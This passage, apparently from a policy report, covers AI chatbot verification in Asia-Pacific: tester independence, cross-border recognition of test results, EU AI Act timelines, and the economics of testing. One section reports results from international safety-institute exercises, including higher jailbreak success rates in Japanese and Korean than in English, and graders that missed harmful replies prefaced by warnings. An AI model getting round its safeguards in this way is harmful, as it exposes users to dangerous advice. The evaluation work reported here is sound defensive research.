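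Insurers, rather than the firms being tested, could pay the testers. An insurer that covers a chatbot's mistakes loses money if the tester misses them, so it has a good reason to hire a strict tester.

A firm that helps the chatbot company build a filter and then tests it is judging its own work. Kalkar and colleagues would therefore ban verifiers from selling advice or repairs to the companies they check. Other professions also limit how much an auditor can depend on one client, often to 10% or 15% of its yearly fees. A small AI testing firm with six equal clients would exceed both limits, since each client would provide about 17% of its fees.

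**Publication.** Under the same proposal, the company and the supervising body would receive the full report, and the public would get a short statement of what the verifier tested, the overall result and its limits. If verifiers published all their results, buyers could see, for example, that one verifier passed 99% of its clients and another 70%. The first might have better clients, but a supervisor could use the gap to decide which verifiers to examine.

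A verifier could also record its plan before testing, so that nobody can drop a question unnoticed after a bad result. If the company withholds records, the verifier should be able to report that the evidence was insufficient, because otherwise companies would gain by withholding them.

Liability to victims gives a verifier more reason to be careful. *Advancing AI Audits for Enhanced AI Governance* (2023), a paper on recruitment AI in Japan, warns that auditors will turn down work if the fee is too low for the possible claims. A discussion draft in the US Congress would instead protect licensed verifiers from lawsuits except for wilful misconduct. That would attract more firms, but it would remove a penalty for carelessness. The PIP case also suggests that lawsuits are too slow to be the main safeguard.

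A public body can repeat some of a verifier's tests, most chosen at random and the rest covering the riskiest products and those that attract complaints. Of these remedies, only repeat testing directly measures how often a verifier is wrong, which a buyer needs to know for the calculation above. It also makes the other remedies more effective, because a supervisor needs evidence before it can stop sending work to a poor verifier.

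### What the region's schemes have adopted

| Remedy | Closest example in Asia-Pacific |
|---|---|
| Random assignment | None among the schemes described here |
| Pooled fees | None for private verifiers, though public institutes have state budgets |
| Separating advice from checking | ISO/IEC 42006 bars certifiers from advising clients on AI management |
| Publication | Singapore's sandbox publishes case studies without results, and Korea's institute withholds some names |
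| Liability | No special rule in Singapore's programme, which leaves the remaining risk with the buyer |
| Testing again | China's officials can try out a service during filing |

International certification has the clearest rules on conflicts of interest, but the company still chooses and pays the certifier. Accreditation assessors may observe an audit, but they do not test the chatbot themselves. China comes closest to the repeat checks in Gujarat, but its officials check whether a service should get a filing number, and any trial they run does not necessarily repeat the laboratory's test.

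The criteria published by Singapore's AI Verify Foundation omit impartiality and any rule on who chooses the tester. This matters less while testing is voluntary, because a company that only wants to improve its chatbot has little use for a flattering report. But it will want one if buyers start requiring a pass.

Vietnam has the most reason to study Gujarat, because companies cannot legally launch systems on the government's list without a certificate. This gives them a strong motive to look for a lenient verifier. The government could assign verifiers from the start, before they have clients they are afraid to lose.

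The bank in Singapore can copy parts of the Gujarat experiment through its contract. It can choose the testing firm itself and have the firm send the full report to the bank and the chatbot company at the same time. It can also ask for every outside test report from the past year, so that the company cannot show only the most favorable one.

Finally, the bank can rerun a random 200 of the tester's 1,000 prompts. If the tester had hidden 20 wrong answers, the sample would have a 99% chance of including at least one. If it had hidden only three, the chance would be 49%, so this check is better at catching a tester that hides many wrong answers than one that hides a few. The company must keep the tested version available for the rerun.

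## Whether one country's result is accepted in another

Suppose the bank in Singapore receives an honest report from a competent tester, and the chatbot company wants to send the same report to the shop in Seoul, the buyer in Tokyo and the airline in Australia. If each of them insists on a new test by a local body, the first report saves the company very little. A national testing facility is therefore worth much more to a multinational if regulators and customers abroad accept its results.

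### Who has to accept the result

In some industries, a regulator must treat a foreign certificate as if a domestic body had issued it. The European Union and Australia have had an agreement of this kind since 1999 for machinery and several other types of product. Australian bodies designated under the agreement can certify that a machine meets EU rules for sale in the EU, and designated EU bodies can do the same for Australian rules.

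In other cases a regulator reads foreign evidence and then decides for itself. Australia's Therapeutic Goods Administration, which regulates medicines and medical devices, accepts documents from certain overseas regulators and certifiers when a company applies to sell a device in Australia. Companies can use this route for AI software that counts as a medical device.

A customer can accept any test result it chooses. In Singapore's 2025 pilot, the Singapore firm AIDX tested a chatbot from the Malaysian company Fourtitude, and no government had to recognise the result.

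The customer's choice matters most for the refund chatbot at present, because no general AI law in its four markets requires a certificate. Legal recognition would matter more for systems that need a certificate in Vietnam. A company with such a system should ask the ministry there whether it recognises any foreign certification bodies before paying one.

### Agreements between accreditation bodies

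Accreditation bodies already agree worldwide to treat one another's work as equivalent. UKAS describes this as "accredited once, accepted everywhere". Since January 2026, a single arrangement has been replacing the separate ones for certifiers and laboratories, according to NATA's *Why Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated matters* (2026). NATA, which accredits laboratories in Australia, is a founding member of Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated. SAC, Singapore's national accreditation body, is a full member, and its existing accreditations remain valid.

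The peer assessments behind the agreement follow a common standard, ISO/IEC 17011. The marks of the two older arrangements stay valid until members have fully adopted the new one, according to IAF (2025), one of the organisations that merged. A buyer may therefore see an old mark on a valid certificate.

The arrangement covers testing laboratories in general, so an accredited chatbot test could in principle be recognised abroad. But the international standard for such tests is unfinished, so a laboratory would have to seek accreditation for its own method and show that the method works.

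The arrangement does not cover the AI Verify Foundation's approval of five testers. In April 2026, the regional agreement did not yet cover AI management certificates.

Even full coverage would not guarantee acceptance abroad, because the arrangement's members are accreditation bodies and can't make promises on behalf of a regulator in Seoul or an airline in Sydney. Many regulators and buyers still rely on accreditation, because it saves them from judging a foreign laboratory themselves.

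### Agreements between governments

Governments can make promises that bind their regulators. The telecommunications arrangement of APEC, the forum of Pacific Rim economies, dates from 1998 and has two stages. In the first, an economy accepts test reports from another's laboratories but still certifies the equipment itself. In the second, it also accepts the other's certificates. Each economy can choose which stages to adopt and with which other economies.

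AI testing could develop the same way. A government that isn't ready to accept a foreign certificate could start by accepting the measurements behind it. But both stages of the telecommunications arrangement rely on written technical requirements, and a laboratory can measure a phone's radio signal much more consistently than a chatbot's politeness.

Newer digital trade agreements mention AI. Members of the Digital Economy Partnership Agreement, which Singapore, Chile and New Zealand signed in 2020 and Korea later joined, undertake to promote frameworks for the responsible use of AI. The Singapore–Australia Digital Economy Agreement has an article on AI cooperation and another on standards and conformity assessment. Officials can use these clauses as a basis for meetings and negotiations, but the clauses do not oblige Australia to accept a chatbot test from Singapore.

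| Arrangement | What members accept or promise | Does it cover tests of a chatbot? |
|---|---|---|
| Worldwide accreditation arrangement | One another's accreditations | Only if a member has accredited a laboratory for that test |
| EU–Australia agreement | Certificates for listed types of product | No |
| APEC telecommunications arrangement | Test reports, or certificates as well, for telecommunications equipment | No |
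| Digital trade agreements with AI clauses | Cooperation on AI governance | They create no duty to accept a result |

### Mapping one framework to another

Singapore has also tried to save companies from answering the same questions twice. In 2023 IMDA and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a mapping between AI Verify and NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organisations. IMDA later mapped AI Verify to ISO/IEC 42001, the management-system standard.

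A mapping is a table that shows which items in one framework correspond to which items in another. Under all three documents, for example, a company should record who is responsible for its AI. The chatbot company can write one record naming these people and use it for all three. If it has already completed AI Verify's checklist, the mapping also shows which parts of the other frameworks it still has to work on.

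This saves preparation, but publishing a mapping does not commit the publisher to accepting a result. NIST does not certify companies that follow its framework, so the company cannot use an AI Verify report to get American approval. The report is not enough for an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate either, because a certifier would still have to interview staff and check that the people named in the document do the work.

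Two frameworks may also require different amounts of evidence for matching items. Under one, a written policy on testing might be enough, while an auditor using the other might ask for the results of the last three tests. A buyer who sees the word "aligned" in a sales brochure should ask who checked the alignment and against which document.

### Joint tests by government institutes

Before one country can rely on another's test, the two need to know whether their laboratories would get the same result. A network of government institutes has been studying this since 2024, first as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and now as the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States, according to the UK AI Security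 Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

In the first exercise, in late 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested the same model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, on the same public questions. Singapore AI Safety Institute's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) gives their scores:

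| Institute | School mathematics, correct answers | Reading comprehension, score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9%, corrected to 96.2% | 77.5 |
| United Kingdom | 94.8% | 73.3 |
| United States | 96.4% | 82.7 |

With a pass mark of 95%, the model would at first have failed in Singapore and passed in the United States. The institutes compared their code and records and found two causes. Their programs extracted the final answer from the model's reply differently, and the institutes set different limits on how much the model could write while working out the answer. The correction changed Singapore's score by more than six points, although the model had not changed. The British score would still have been just below 95%, by less than its margin of error.

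The reading scores differed because the American team let the model reason step by step and spent more time improving its instructions, while the other two teams gave it simple ones. None of the teams made a mistake. A tester who wants to know what a model can do at its best has good reason to improve the instructions, but a bank cares more about how the chatbot performs with the instructions its supplier uses.

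*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the second exercise, which tested two models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages, including Cantonese, Mandarin, Japanese, Korean and Malay. The prompts covered privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and attempts to get round a model's safeguards. Human reviewers found 85% of one model's replies acceptable on average and 74% of the other's. Safeguards were generally slightly weaker outside English, but privacy safeguards were weaker in English than in several other languages.

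The gap was much wider for attacks on the safeguards. Japan's institute found that attacks on one model succeeded 64% of the time in Japanese and 26% in English. For the other model, the figures were 33% and 23%. Korea's institute examined 127 cases in which both the replies and the results differed between Korean and English. The attack succeeded only in Korean in 98 cases and only in English in 29.

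Grading was another source of disagreement. A third model graded the replies, and its verdicts differed from those of the human reviewers in 19% of Japanese cases and 7% of Korean ones. In one Japanese set of 400 prompts, reviewers judged 111 replies from the two models unacceptable, but the automated grader had passed 59 of them. These replies often began with a warning and then gave the harmful advice anyway.

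The human reviewers were not perfectly consistent either. The four who marked the Korean replies often disagreed, and some changed their minds when they looked again. The Japanese reviewers could see the automated verdict while they worked, which may have influenced them.

In the third exercise, on AI agents, Seah and colleagues found further causes of disagreement. Some teams translated a name in a task but not in the software tool the agent had to use. The tool then failed, and someone who saw only the score might have blamed the agent.

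The British, Australian and EU teams also tested whether two models could solve cybersecurity puzzles, giving them ten attempts at each. In one set of 79 puzzles, one model succeeded on some attempts and failed on others for 45 puzzles, and the other model did so for 39. Two laboratories that tried each puzzle once could easily disagree through luck alone. Five attempts made the results noticeably steadier, but ten added little more.

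The choice of puzzles affected the success rate more than any setting the teams changed. Two countries could therefore agree on every other technical detail and still reach different conclusions about a model because one chose harder puzzles.

In July 2026 the network completed its first guidance on good practice for third-party testers. It covers how to choose a benchmark, which settings and scoring rules to keep the same, and what records to keep. If a laboratory in Singapore follows the guidance, a laboratory in Seoul will be able to repeat its tests, but the guidance does not require anyone in Seoul to accept the Singapore laboratory's report.

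### The EU AI Act

Asian exporters face a harder problem in the European Union, whose AI Act has detailed rules on who may check a system and applies to companies outside the EU that sell AI systems there. The Act requires a conformity assessment before a high-risk system is sold, but in many cases the company can do the assessment itself.

A company that sells software for ranking job applicants or scoring borrowers assesses its own system. It can include a test report from Singapore in its technical file, where a European regulator may later read it. This requires no recognition agreement, because the company remains responsible for the claim that its system complies. It can also choose to hire an approved assessor, for example to satisfy a customer.

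Outside assessment matters most for biometric systems and for AI inside products that already need it. The EU calls its approved assessors notified bodies. *Notified bodies*, Standard Intelligence's simplified guide to the EU AI Act, describes them as compulsory for biometric identification outside law enforcement. Article 43 of the Act exempts companies that fully apply the EU's harmonised standards, which are written to match the law. But the European Commission has named the lack of these standards, along with delays in designating assessors, as an obstacle to applying the Act. Until the standards exist, a maker of facial recognition software cannot use the exemption.

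According to *Article 39*, a page in the European Commission's online guide to the Act, a laboratory in Korea or Singapore can become a notified body only if its country has an agreement with the EU. The laboratory must also meet the Act's requirements for notified bodies or an equivalent level. EU lawmakers want the Commission to actively pursue more of these agreements, according to the European Commission's *Recital 127*.

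The EU's older agreements with Australia and Japan list particular types of product and long predate the AI Act, so they may not let an Australian or Japanese body assess a biometric system. The more practical route today is to hire a notified body in Europe. Under Article 33 of the Act, that body may subcontract specific tasks to a qualified laboratory if the client agrees, but it remains fully responsible for the work. A laboratory in Singapore could therefore do some of the measuring while the European body makes the decision.

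Exporters have more time to prepare than they expected because an amending regulation published on 24 July 2026 postponed the high-risk rules (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026). The table combines the new deadlines from FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, with the other dates that 이 and 남 (2026) report in *EU AI법 집행 본격화…"국내 영향 제한, 대응은 필수"*.

| Date | What applies in the EU |
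|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | Companies must tell people when they are dealing with AI and label deepfakes |
| 2 December 2026 | AI systems already on the market must mark their output in a form machines can read |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as hiring and credit scoring |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices and machinery |

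The refund chatbot would normally need only the notice and the marking, as in Korea, and neither would require an outside assessor. A company that makes hiring software has until December 2027 to comply. The Korean law firm Hwawoo warns such companies that the EU has postponed the deadline but kept the requirements, and advises them to use the extra time to classify their systems and prepare documents.

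### Differences in law, secrecy and rivalry

Even if two laboratories measure the same way, their countries may disagree about what counts as a bad answer. In the language exercise, one prompt tested whether a model would help someone infringe the copyright in T. S. Eliot's poem *The Waste Land*. A Canadian reviewer marking the Cantonese replies pointed out that the copyright had expired in Canada, so helping would have been legal there. Vij and colleagues also report a prompt for which only one of the two models gave an answer that fitted Korean law.

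China is the region's clearest case of a country that tests for different risks. Its standard lists 31 risks, including harm to the national image, which a tester in Australia would have no reason to look for. Passing an Australian test therefore would not establish that a chatbot meets the Chinese standard, even if the two countries fully trusted each other's laboratories.

A requirement to test in the local language is easier to defend than a general rule that only domestic laboratories may do the testing. The evidence from Japan and Korea supports requiring prompts in Japanese or Korean and reviewers who know the language well, but it doesn't show that the laboratory has to be in Tokyo or Seoul. A Singapore firm with good Korean reviewers could meet the same need, and so could a partnership between the two countries' testers.

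Secrecy is harder to overcome. The network's Canadian member has called for evaluators to share as much as they can but withhold dangerous material, such as test questions about chemical and biological weapons. That is sensible, but a foreign government then has to trust a result it cannot repeat. Close allies may accept such results. Other governments will probably run their own tests, and few would let a rival's laboratory decide whether a model is safe to use in their power grid.

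National interests also affect the institutes that work together. NIST (2026) said in February that its AI centre would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the network, alongside high-quality measurement. One goal of Australia's AI Safety Institute is to shape international governance in Australia's interests. Each government therefore has a reason to prefer methods that suit its own companies, though this doesn't make the institutes' measurements wrong.

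The region's testing centres also compete. Singapore wants approved testers to do business there, and the head of Korea's institute hopes Korea can become a neutral inspector of American and Chinese systems. A country's testers gain customers when other countries accept their results, but they may lose some to foreign testers when their own country accepts foreign results. Reciprocal agreements deal with this by requiring both sides to open their markets at the same time.

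Regulators can accept part of a foreign result. For the refund chatbot, a Korean buyer could rely on a Singapore test of the parts that are the same everywhere, such as the rule that stops one customer from seeing another's records. The buyer could then order a smaller test in Korean, using the shop's own refund policy. The Singapore report would have to list each part's results separately, and the company would have to prove that both countries use the same version of the chatbot.

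### ASEAN's efforts

ASEAN's eleven members have very different AI rules. Singapore is the only one in the international network of AI safety institutes, so the others do not take part when the network's members agree on testing methods.

ASEAN published a voluntary *Guide on AI Governance and Ethics* in 2024 and later expanded it to cover generative AI. The guide gives companies common principles, such as transparency and human oversight, but it has no pass marks or list of approved laboratories. Following the guide does not give a company any result that regulators in member countries, such as Vietnam, must accept.

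In 2025 ASEAN's leaders backed a regional AI safety network. Such a network could write shared test questions in Thai, Vietnamese, Indonesian and other languages that global benchmarks cover poorly. Malaysia has promoted the idea. By early 2025 its National AI Office had set up separate groups on AI safety, regulation and sovereignty, according to Aw (2025) in *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region*. A country concerned about sovereignty may accept shared test questions more readily than another country's test results.

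ASEAN has made mutual recognition work for simpler products. Its members signed an arrangement in 2002 to accept test reports and certificates for electrical and electronic equipment from listed bodies in other member countries. To do the same for AI, they would need common requirements, a list of competent laboratories and a promise from each regulator to accept those laboratories' results. They could begin with a narrow test, such as whether a chatbot tells users in the local language that they are talking to a machine, because testers in different countries are likely to agree on the result.

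## Who pays for verification and what it saves

If a Korean buyer accepts half of a Singapore test report, the chatbot company saves about half the cost of a second test. Somebody still has to pay for the first test, and the company will usually do so only if a law, a customer, an insurer or concern for its reputation gives it a reason. A testing facility that cannot attract enough paying companies will need public money.

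### Why companies pay for a check

A legal duty creates the steadiest demand for verification because every seller has to meet it. Such duties are rare in the region, and governments can postpone or drop them. According to Computer Weekly's *Ada Lovelace use market forces to professionalise AI assurance*, the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, found in July 2025 that the EU AI Act and New York City's law on hiring software had given companies an incentive to buy outside checks. The institute expected a global shift towards deregulation to weaken that incentive, so it asked practitioners how market pressure could replace it. A year later the EU postponed its rules on hiring software by 16 months, which gave vendors less reason to hurry.

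Large customers can demand evidence even where no AI law requires it. A bank in Singapore will pass its regulator's questions to a company selling it a chatbot, and the company has to answer them or lose the sale. But each bank may send a different questionnaire, so one verification report will save money only if it covers most of them.

An insurer could offer a lower premium to companies that test. In an invented example, a company's chatbot has a 2% chance each year of causing a $1 million loss, so the expected loss is $20,000 a year. A test that halves the chance is worth $10,000 a year to the insurer. If the test costs $20,000, the discount would take at least two years to cover it, and the chatbot will probably change a good deal in that time. If the possible loss were $10 million, the discount could cover the test in about ten weeks.

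In Britain, the most common motive for buying AI assurance (testing, auditing and related services, including advice) seems to be reputation. *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024), from the British government's science and technology department (DSIT), reports that most buyers want to limit damage to their reputation. In focus groups, members of the public judged technology by familiar brands, word of mouth and certification marks, and often did not want the details. A company that buys assurance to protect its reputation may therefore prefer a well-known mark to a demanding test.

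Specialised assurance firms in Britain sell mainly to finance, life sciences and pharmaceuticals, where customers already pay for other kinds of checks. In British defence and security, both supply and demand remain limited despite the high stakes, according to techUK's *Growing the UK's AI assurance market in defence and security* (2026).

### Korea's procurement advantages

A government can also create demand through its purchases. Article 16 of Korea's AI Basic Act requires state bodies to consider certain AI products and services first when they buy. Since July 2026, companies have been able to get confirmation from the science ministry that their products use AI. KOSA, an industry association, takes the applications, and TTA, which also certifies manufacturing AI, does the technical review. ZDNet Korea reported in September that the procedure takes up to 45 days.

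The confirmation has brought several advantages since August:

- For contracts in which the state approves several suppliers of similar products, two competing firms are now enough instead of three.
- Some bid reviews add 1.5 points to the technical score.
- Software suppliers can obtain certain fixed-price contracts without the usual record of past deliveries.
- A company can use the confirmation as technical evidence when it applies for "innovation product" status, NewsTomato adds.

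For a small vendor, the exemption from showing past deliveries may be worth more than the bonus points, because a new company has none to show. But Bang Seok-ho, who heads the AI industry centre at the law firm Lin, told a seminar that confirmation is legally entirely different from verification and does not establish that a product is safe or reliable. The scheme therefore gives companies good reason to seek a government document without further encouraging them to test their chatbots.

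Individual public bodies have begun to ask for more than the ministry's confirmation. In late November 2026, Edaily reported that the Korea National Oil Corporation and the National Cancer Center were asking for bias checks, explainable results and an assessment of data-leak risks in their AI tenders. A vendor could hold the confirmation and still have no evidence about bias to give the cancer centre. If more agencies write such requirements, they will probably bring testing firms more work than the confirmation scheme does, because bidders will need evidence of how their products behave.

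Two tenders are too few to show how common these requirements are, and it is unclear from them whether an agency will accept a vendor's own results. Britain chose an easier starting point. In 2024 DSIT was developing a free self-assessment tool, AI Management Essentials, and hoped to build it into government purchasing. That would spread good habits among suppliers without creating much work for outside testers.

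Bang also warned companies not to think only about winning the bid. An AI product keeps changing after delivery, so the contract should state who pays for data updates and who is responsible if an update lets attackers in. Korea's innovation-product scheme requires a prototype that works in real conditions, but it assesses the product at delivery. A public buyer that wants new tests after each update should budget for them from the start, or the vendor will have a reason to skip them.

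### What one test saves across several markets

A company that sells in *n* markets and pays *C* for a separate test in each spends *nC*. Suppose it first pays *C* for a test at a regional hub, and each market then accepts the hub's result in place of a share *r* of its own test. The company now spends:

C + n(1 − r)C

The difference between the two totals is (nr − 1)C, so the hub saves money only if *r* is greater than 1/*n*. With eight markets, each has to accept more than 12.5% of the hub's work. With the refund chatbot's four markets, the threshold is 25%.

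The table uses invented figures for eight markets. A price of $20,000 per test would correspond to 100 hours at $200 an hour, the top of the range of 50 to 100 hours that tests took in Singapore's pilot. Eight separate tests would cost $160,000.

| Share of each local test that the hub replaces | Hub test | Eight reduced local tests | Total | Compared with eight full tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
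| 10% | $20,000 | $144,000 | $164,000 | $4,000 more |
| 50% | $20,000 | $80,000 | $100,000 | $60,000 less |

The share *r* refers to money, not to the number of questions. A tester in Seoul has to read the documents, set up an account and write a report however few questions remain. If that fixed work is a quarter of the price, dropping half of the questions cuts the bill by only 37.5%, and the saving across eight markets falls from $60,000 to $40,000.

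The formula also assumes that the hub's test is an extra one. If the chatbot company has to test in Singapore anyway and the bank there accepts the whole report, the company pays *C* once in Singapore and reduced fees in its other markets. Any acceptance abroad then saves money. With four markets, if the Singapore report replaces half of each remaining test, the bill falls from $80,000 to $50,000. A company should therefore look first for a hub in a country where it already needs a test.

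Savings are largest when one check completely replaces another. In April 2026 Korea announced that it would merge two overlapping security checks on cloud services for public bodies, run separately by the science ministry and the National Intelligence Service. 박 (2026), in *공공 클라우드 보안인증, 국정원 단일체제 일원화*, reports that the change should greatly reduce the cost and time of certification. If the two checks had cost the same and one replaced both at that price, a company would save half. A government can order its own agencies to merge their checks, but merging Korean and Singaporean checks would require both governments to agree.

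### How many tests a facility has to sell

A testing facility has fixed costs, such as premises, computers, managers and the upkeep of its question banks, whether or not any clients come. Each test also adds costs for the testers' time and for running the model. If the fixed costs are *F* a year, the price of a test is *P* and each test adds a cost of *V*, the facility breaks even at this number of tests a year:

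F ÷ (P − V)

In the first row below, a facility with $2 million in fixed costs charges $20,000 for a test that costs it $12,000 to run. It keeps $8,000 from each test, so it needs 250 tests a year to cover its fixed costs. All the figures are illustrative except the fixed cost in the last row, which is the whole budget of Korea's AI Safety Institute.

| Case | Fixed cost to recover | Price | Cost per test | Tests needed each year |
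|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fees only | $2 million | $20,000 | $12,000 | 250 |
| Lower price | $2 million | $16,000 | $12,000 | 500 |
| Half the fixed cost from the state | $1 million | $20,000 | $12,000 | 125 |
| Fixed costs as large as the Korean institute's budget | $5.9 million | $20,000 | $12,000 | About 740 |

Cutting the price by 20% doubles the number of tests the facility has to sell. Even 250 tests a year is about eight times the rate at which Korea's institute has tested models, and about ten times the rate of Singapore's pilot and sandbox. Neither was trying to sell as many tests as possible, so paying clients might come faster, but a new facility should not count on hundreds in its first year.

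Acceptance abroad limits what the facility can charge. A company gains from a hub test only if the price is below *nrC*, the total the test saves in local fees. For a company with four markets that each accept 20% of the hub's work, that limit is $16,000, the lower price in the table. If each accepts half, it rises to $40,000. Persuading buyers in Seoul and Tokyo to accept more of each report may therefore help a facility's finances more than cutting its costs.

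### Public budgets, fees and mixed funding

Public money suits work that benefits companies other than the one that pays. Frontier Economics' *Unlocking the growth potential of the UK's AI assurance market*, a summary by the consultancy behind the British market estimates, lists these "positive externalities" among four reasons the market is smaller than it could be. If the chatbot company pays a tester to find a new way around the model's safeguards, every other company that licenses the model can benefit from the repair. The chatbot company has little reason to pay for benefits to others, so it will buy less testing than would be best for everyone.

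The other three reasons are information asymmetries, uncertainty about the AI market and coordination failure. A bank that cannot tell good testing from bad will not pay extra for the good kind. A tester unsure which products will sell may put off developing methods to test them. A vendor may wait for buyers to agree on a report format while the buyers wait to see what vendors offer.

With user fees, the company that wants the result pays for it, and the number of testers can grow with demand. But companies then pay their own testers, which creates the conflict of interest that researchers found among Gujarat's pollution auditors, and the fees are a heavier burden on small companies. In a mixed model, the state pays some of the fixed costs or part of each client's fee.

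| Funding | Example | Money involved | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public budget | Korea's AI Safety Institute | 8.9 billion won ($5.9 million) | The budget limits how many systems it can test |
| Public budget | An Australian institute, as Good Ancestors' *Pre-Budget Submission 2025-26* (2025) proposed | A$8 million to A$50 million a year | The same limit |
| User fees | A basic audit of a leading AI developer | An estimated $300,000 to $600,000 | Far too expensive for most companies |
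| Mixed | Private testing in Singapore's sandbox | No charge for the government's help; the tester sets its own fee | The client still chooses and pays the tester |
| Mixed | Britain's AI Assurance Innovation Fund | £11 million | It pays for new methods, not routine tests |

Singapore's free accreditation is a small subsidy to testing firms, and it benefits the client only if the firms lower their fees. Subsidizing the client's fee, which Singapore considered in 2025, would help the chatbot company more directly. But that money would be easy to waste, because if the state paid half of every fee without checking the work, weak testers would get the same subsidy per dollar charged as good ones.

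Grants for new methods can be fairly small. Britain's Fairness Innovation Challenge gave just over £500,000 to four teams developing ways to audit AI for bias, or about £125,000 each. But *Assuring growth* (2024), from the British think tank Social Market Foundation, called for £10 million in seed funding and £50 million in prizes and payments for reaching technical goals. With prizes, the state pays only for success, but inventors need other money until then, which gives established companies an advantage.

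The most sensible way to split the costs of a public facility in Asia-Pacific is probably for the state to pay for shared question banks and secure computers, and for clients to pay for the hours spent testing their own products. The facility would then need far fewer clients to stay open, and companies could not order unlimited testing at the taxpayer's expense.

### How large the market might become

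The most detailed figures come from Britain. Frontier Economics estimated for DSIT that 524 firms there sold AI assurance goods and services in 2024. It also estimated that these firms employed about 12,600 people and produced £1.01 billion of gross value added, which is their sales minus the cost of the goods and services they bought in.

Only 84 of the 524 firms in these figures specialise in AI assurance, and they account for £0.36 billion, or about £4.3 million each. The rest are 225 AI developers, 182 diversified firms such as general consultancies, and 33 companies that mainly use AI themselves. The count covers advice and training as well as technical tools. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) cites over 524 firms in one place and 161 UK-based assurance firms in another, and it describes independent providers as a relatively small part of the market.

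Frontier Economics also projected that the market would reach £6.53 billion by 2035 if it kept growing as it had over the previous five years, even with many of today's barriers in place. That requires growth of about 18% a year from the 2024 figure. The roadmap's larger figure, £18.8 billion, requires about 30% a year and assumes that barriers to the wider use of AI fall, so investors should treat it as the result of a hopeful scenario. The potential market is "over" £18.8 billion in the roadmap but "as much as" £18.8 billion in the minister's statement to Parliament, according to Parallel Parliament's *Wednesday 3rd September 2025* (2025).

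Global estimates are larger still. In a press release, the Social Market Foundation put the world market at $276 billion by 2030 and said Britain could gain more than £18 billion a year by then, five years earlier than in the government's scenario. Staff at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, wrote the underlying paper, which asked the government to support the industry. Good Ancestors, an Australian advocacy group, cited the same $276 billion six months later to argue for an AI safety institute, but this repetition does not make the figure more reliable.

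DSIT has an interest too, because it promotes the industry it was measuring. It does acknowledge in its report that demand is uncertain, and estimates the gap between what British suppliers earn and what customers might be willing to spend at between £1.08 billion and £5.05 billion.

### What holds the British market back

The British roadmap names four barriers: quality, skills, access to information and innovation. Buyers cannot easily tell whether an assurance service is any good, and the organisations that currently certify people to do this work are not accredited by UKAS. The roadmap cites a World Privacy Forum report in which 38% of the AI governance tools examined may have used measures that could cause harm. Firms struggle to hire people who understand machine learning, law and standards, and many train their auditors in-house.

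Clients often hesitate to show a tester their training data or internal documents because they fear for their trade secrets or don't know how much the tester needs. A list of the information each kind of check requires would help, and the British government wants a consortium of industry and professional bodies to prepare one. The roadmap also lists weak incentives to invest and a shortage of places where developers and testers can do research together as barriers to innovation.

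The government compared three ways to improve quality:

| Remedy | What it vouches for | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional certification or registration | The individual tester or auditor | Buyers can see that a firm employs qualified people | Training and qualifications barely exist yet |
| Process certification | A method, such as a bias audit | Different firms' services become more consistent | It is slow and costly, and best practice is still changing |
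| Accreditation | The firm | International standards could help it sell abroad | Few suitable standards exist |

Britain chose to begin with professional certification. A new consortium will first write a voluntary code of ethics and a list of the skills that assurance work needs, and certification or registration may follow. The British plan will take years to produce a register. Singapore began with firms, so the bank already has a short list to call. But people keep a professional qualification when they change employers, which should help small testing firms compete.

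Neither choice creates demand for assurance. Frontier Economics suggests five policies, including incentives to buy assurance and efforts to raise awareness of AI risks. In the survey for DSIT, only 44% of business leaders felt comfortable showing that their AI systems complied with existing British rules. Only 35% knew of red teaming, compared with 94% for performance testing, so testing firms may have to explain their services to potential customers before they can sell them.

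### Becoming the region's testing hub

Supporters of a hub expect it to earn money from foreign clients, attract companies and give the host country influence over standards. The Good Ancestors submission argues that Australia could export AI assurance because of its position in the region and its experience with mining safety, aviation standards and food biosecurity. It also argues that an institute would reassure a public that is unusually worried about AI, and that businesses would then adopt AI faster.

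The submission puts the institute's cost at between 0.001% and 0.1% of the A$45 billion to A$600 billion a year that AI might add to the Australian economy by 2030. This shows only that the institute would be cheap, because AI would bring most of that benefit without it. A fairer test is whether the institute would add more to the benefit than it costs. In the least favourable case, with a A$50 million institute and a A$45 billion benefit, it would have to increase the benefit by about 0.11%. That is a small increase, but nobody has measured whether testing institutes speed up AI adoption.

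*AI 2035* (Kim, Phillips and colleagues, 2026) makes a more diplomatic case. The paper comes from the Menzies Research Centre, a think tank linked to Australia's Liberal Party. It proposes that Australia become a regional hub for testing and applying democratic AI standards, with an Indo-Pacific centre to develop a certification framework that like-minded countries could adopt. Other countries might welcome the framework but could do the testing at home, which would bring Australia influence but very little export income. The paper also wants government purchasing to favour Australian products where they are competitive, and a foreign developer might wonder whether the same government's testers would be neutral.

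Singapore accredits testing firms for free if they do business in the country, giving up fees in the hope of gaining jobs and expertise. Its 2025 pilot attracted foreign testers, but they may not stay, and they might have come without the scheme. Britain's experience is mildly encouraging, since between 47% and 69% of British suppliers are in London, close to the banks that buy from them. Singapore also has banks and regional head offices nearby.

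The facility that breaks even at 250 tests would collect only $5 million a year in fees, less than the budget of Korea's institute. The main justification for a hub therefore has to be its effects on other businesses, which are harder to measure than fee revenue and easier to exaggerate.

Hubs also divide the market. If Singapore, Australia and Korea each built the $2 million facility, together they would need 750 tests a year instead of 250. Unless demand tripled, some would need permanent subsidies. The region would do better with one facility for each kind of difficult testing, such as for robots or cyberattacks, and with local firms testing ordinary chatbots in local languages.

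### Small firms and incumbents

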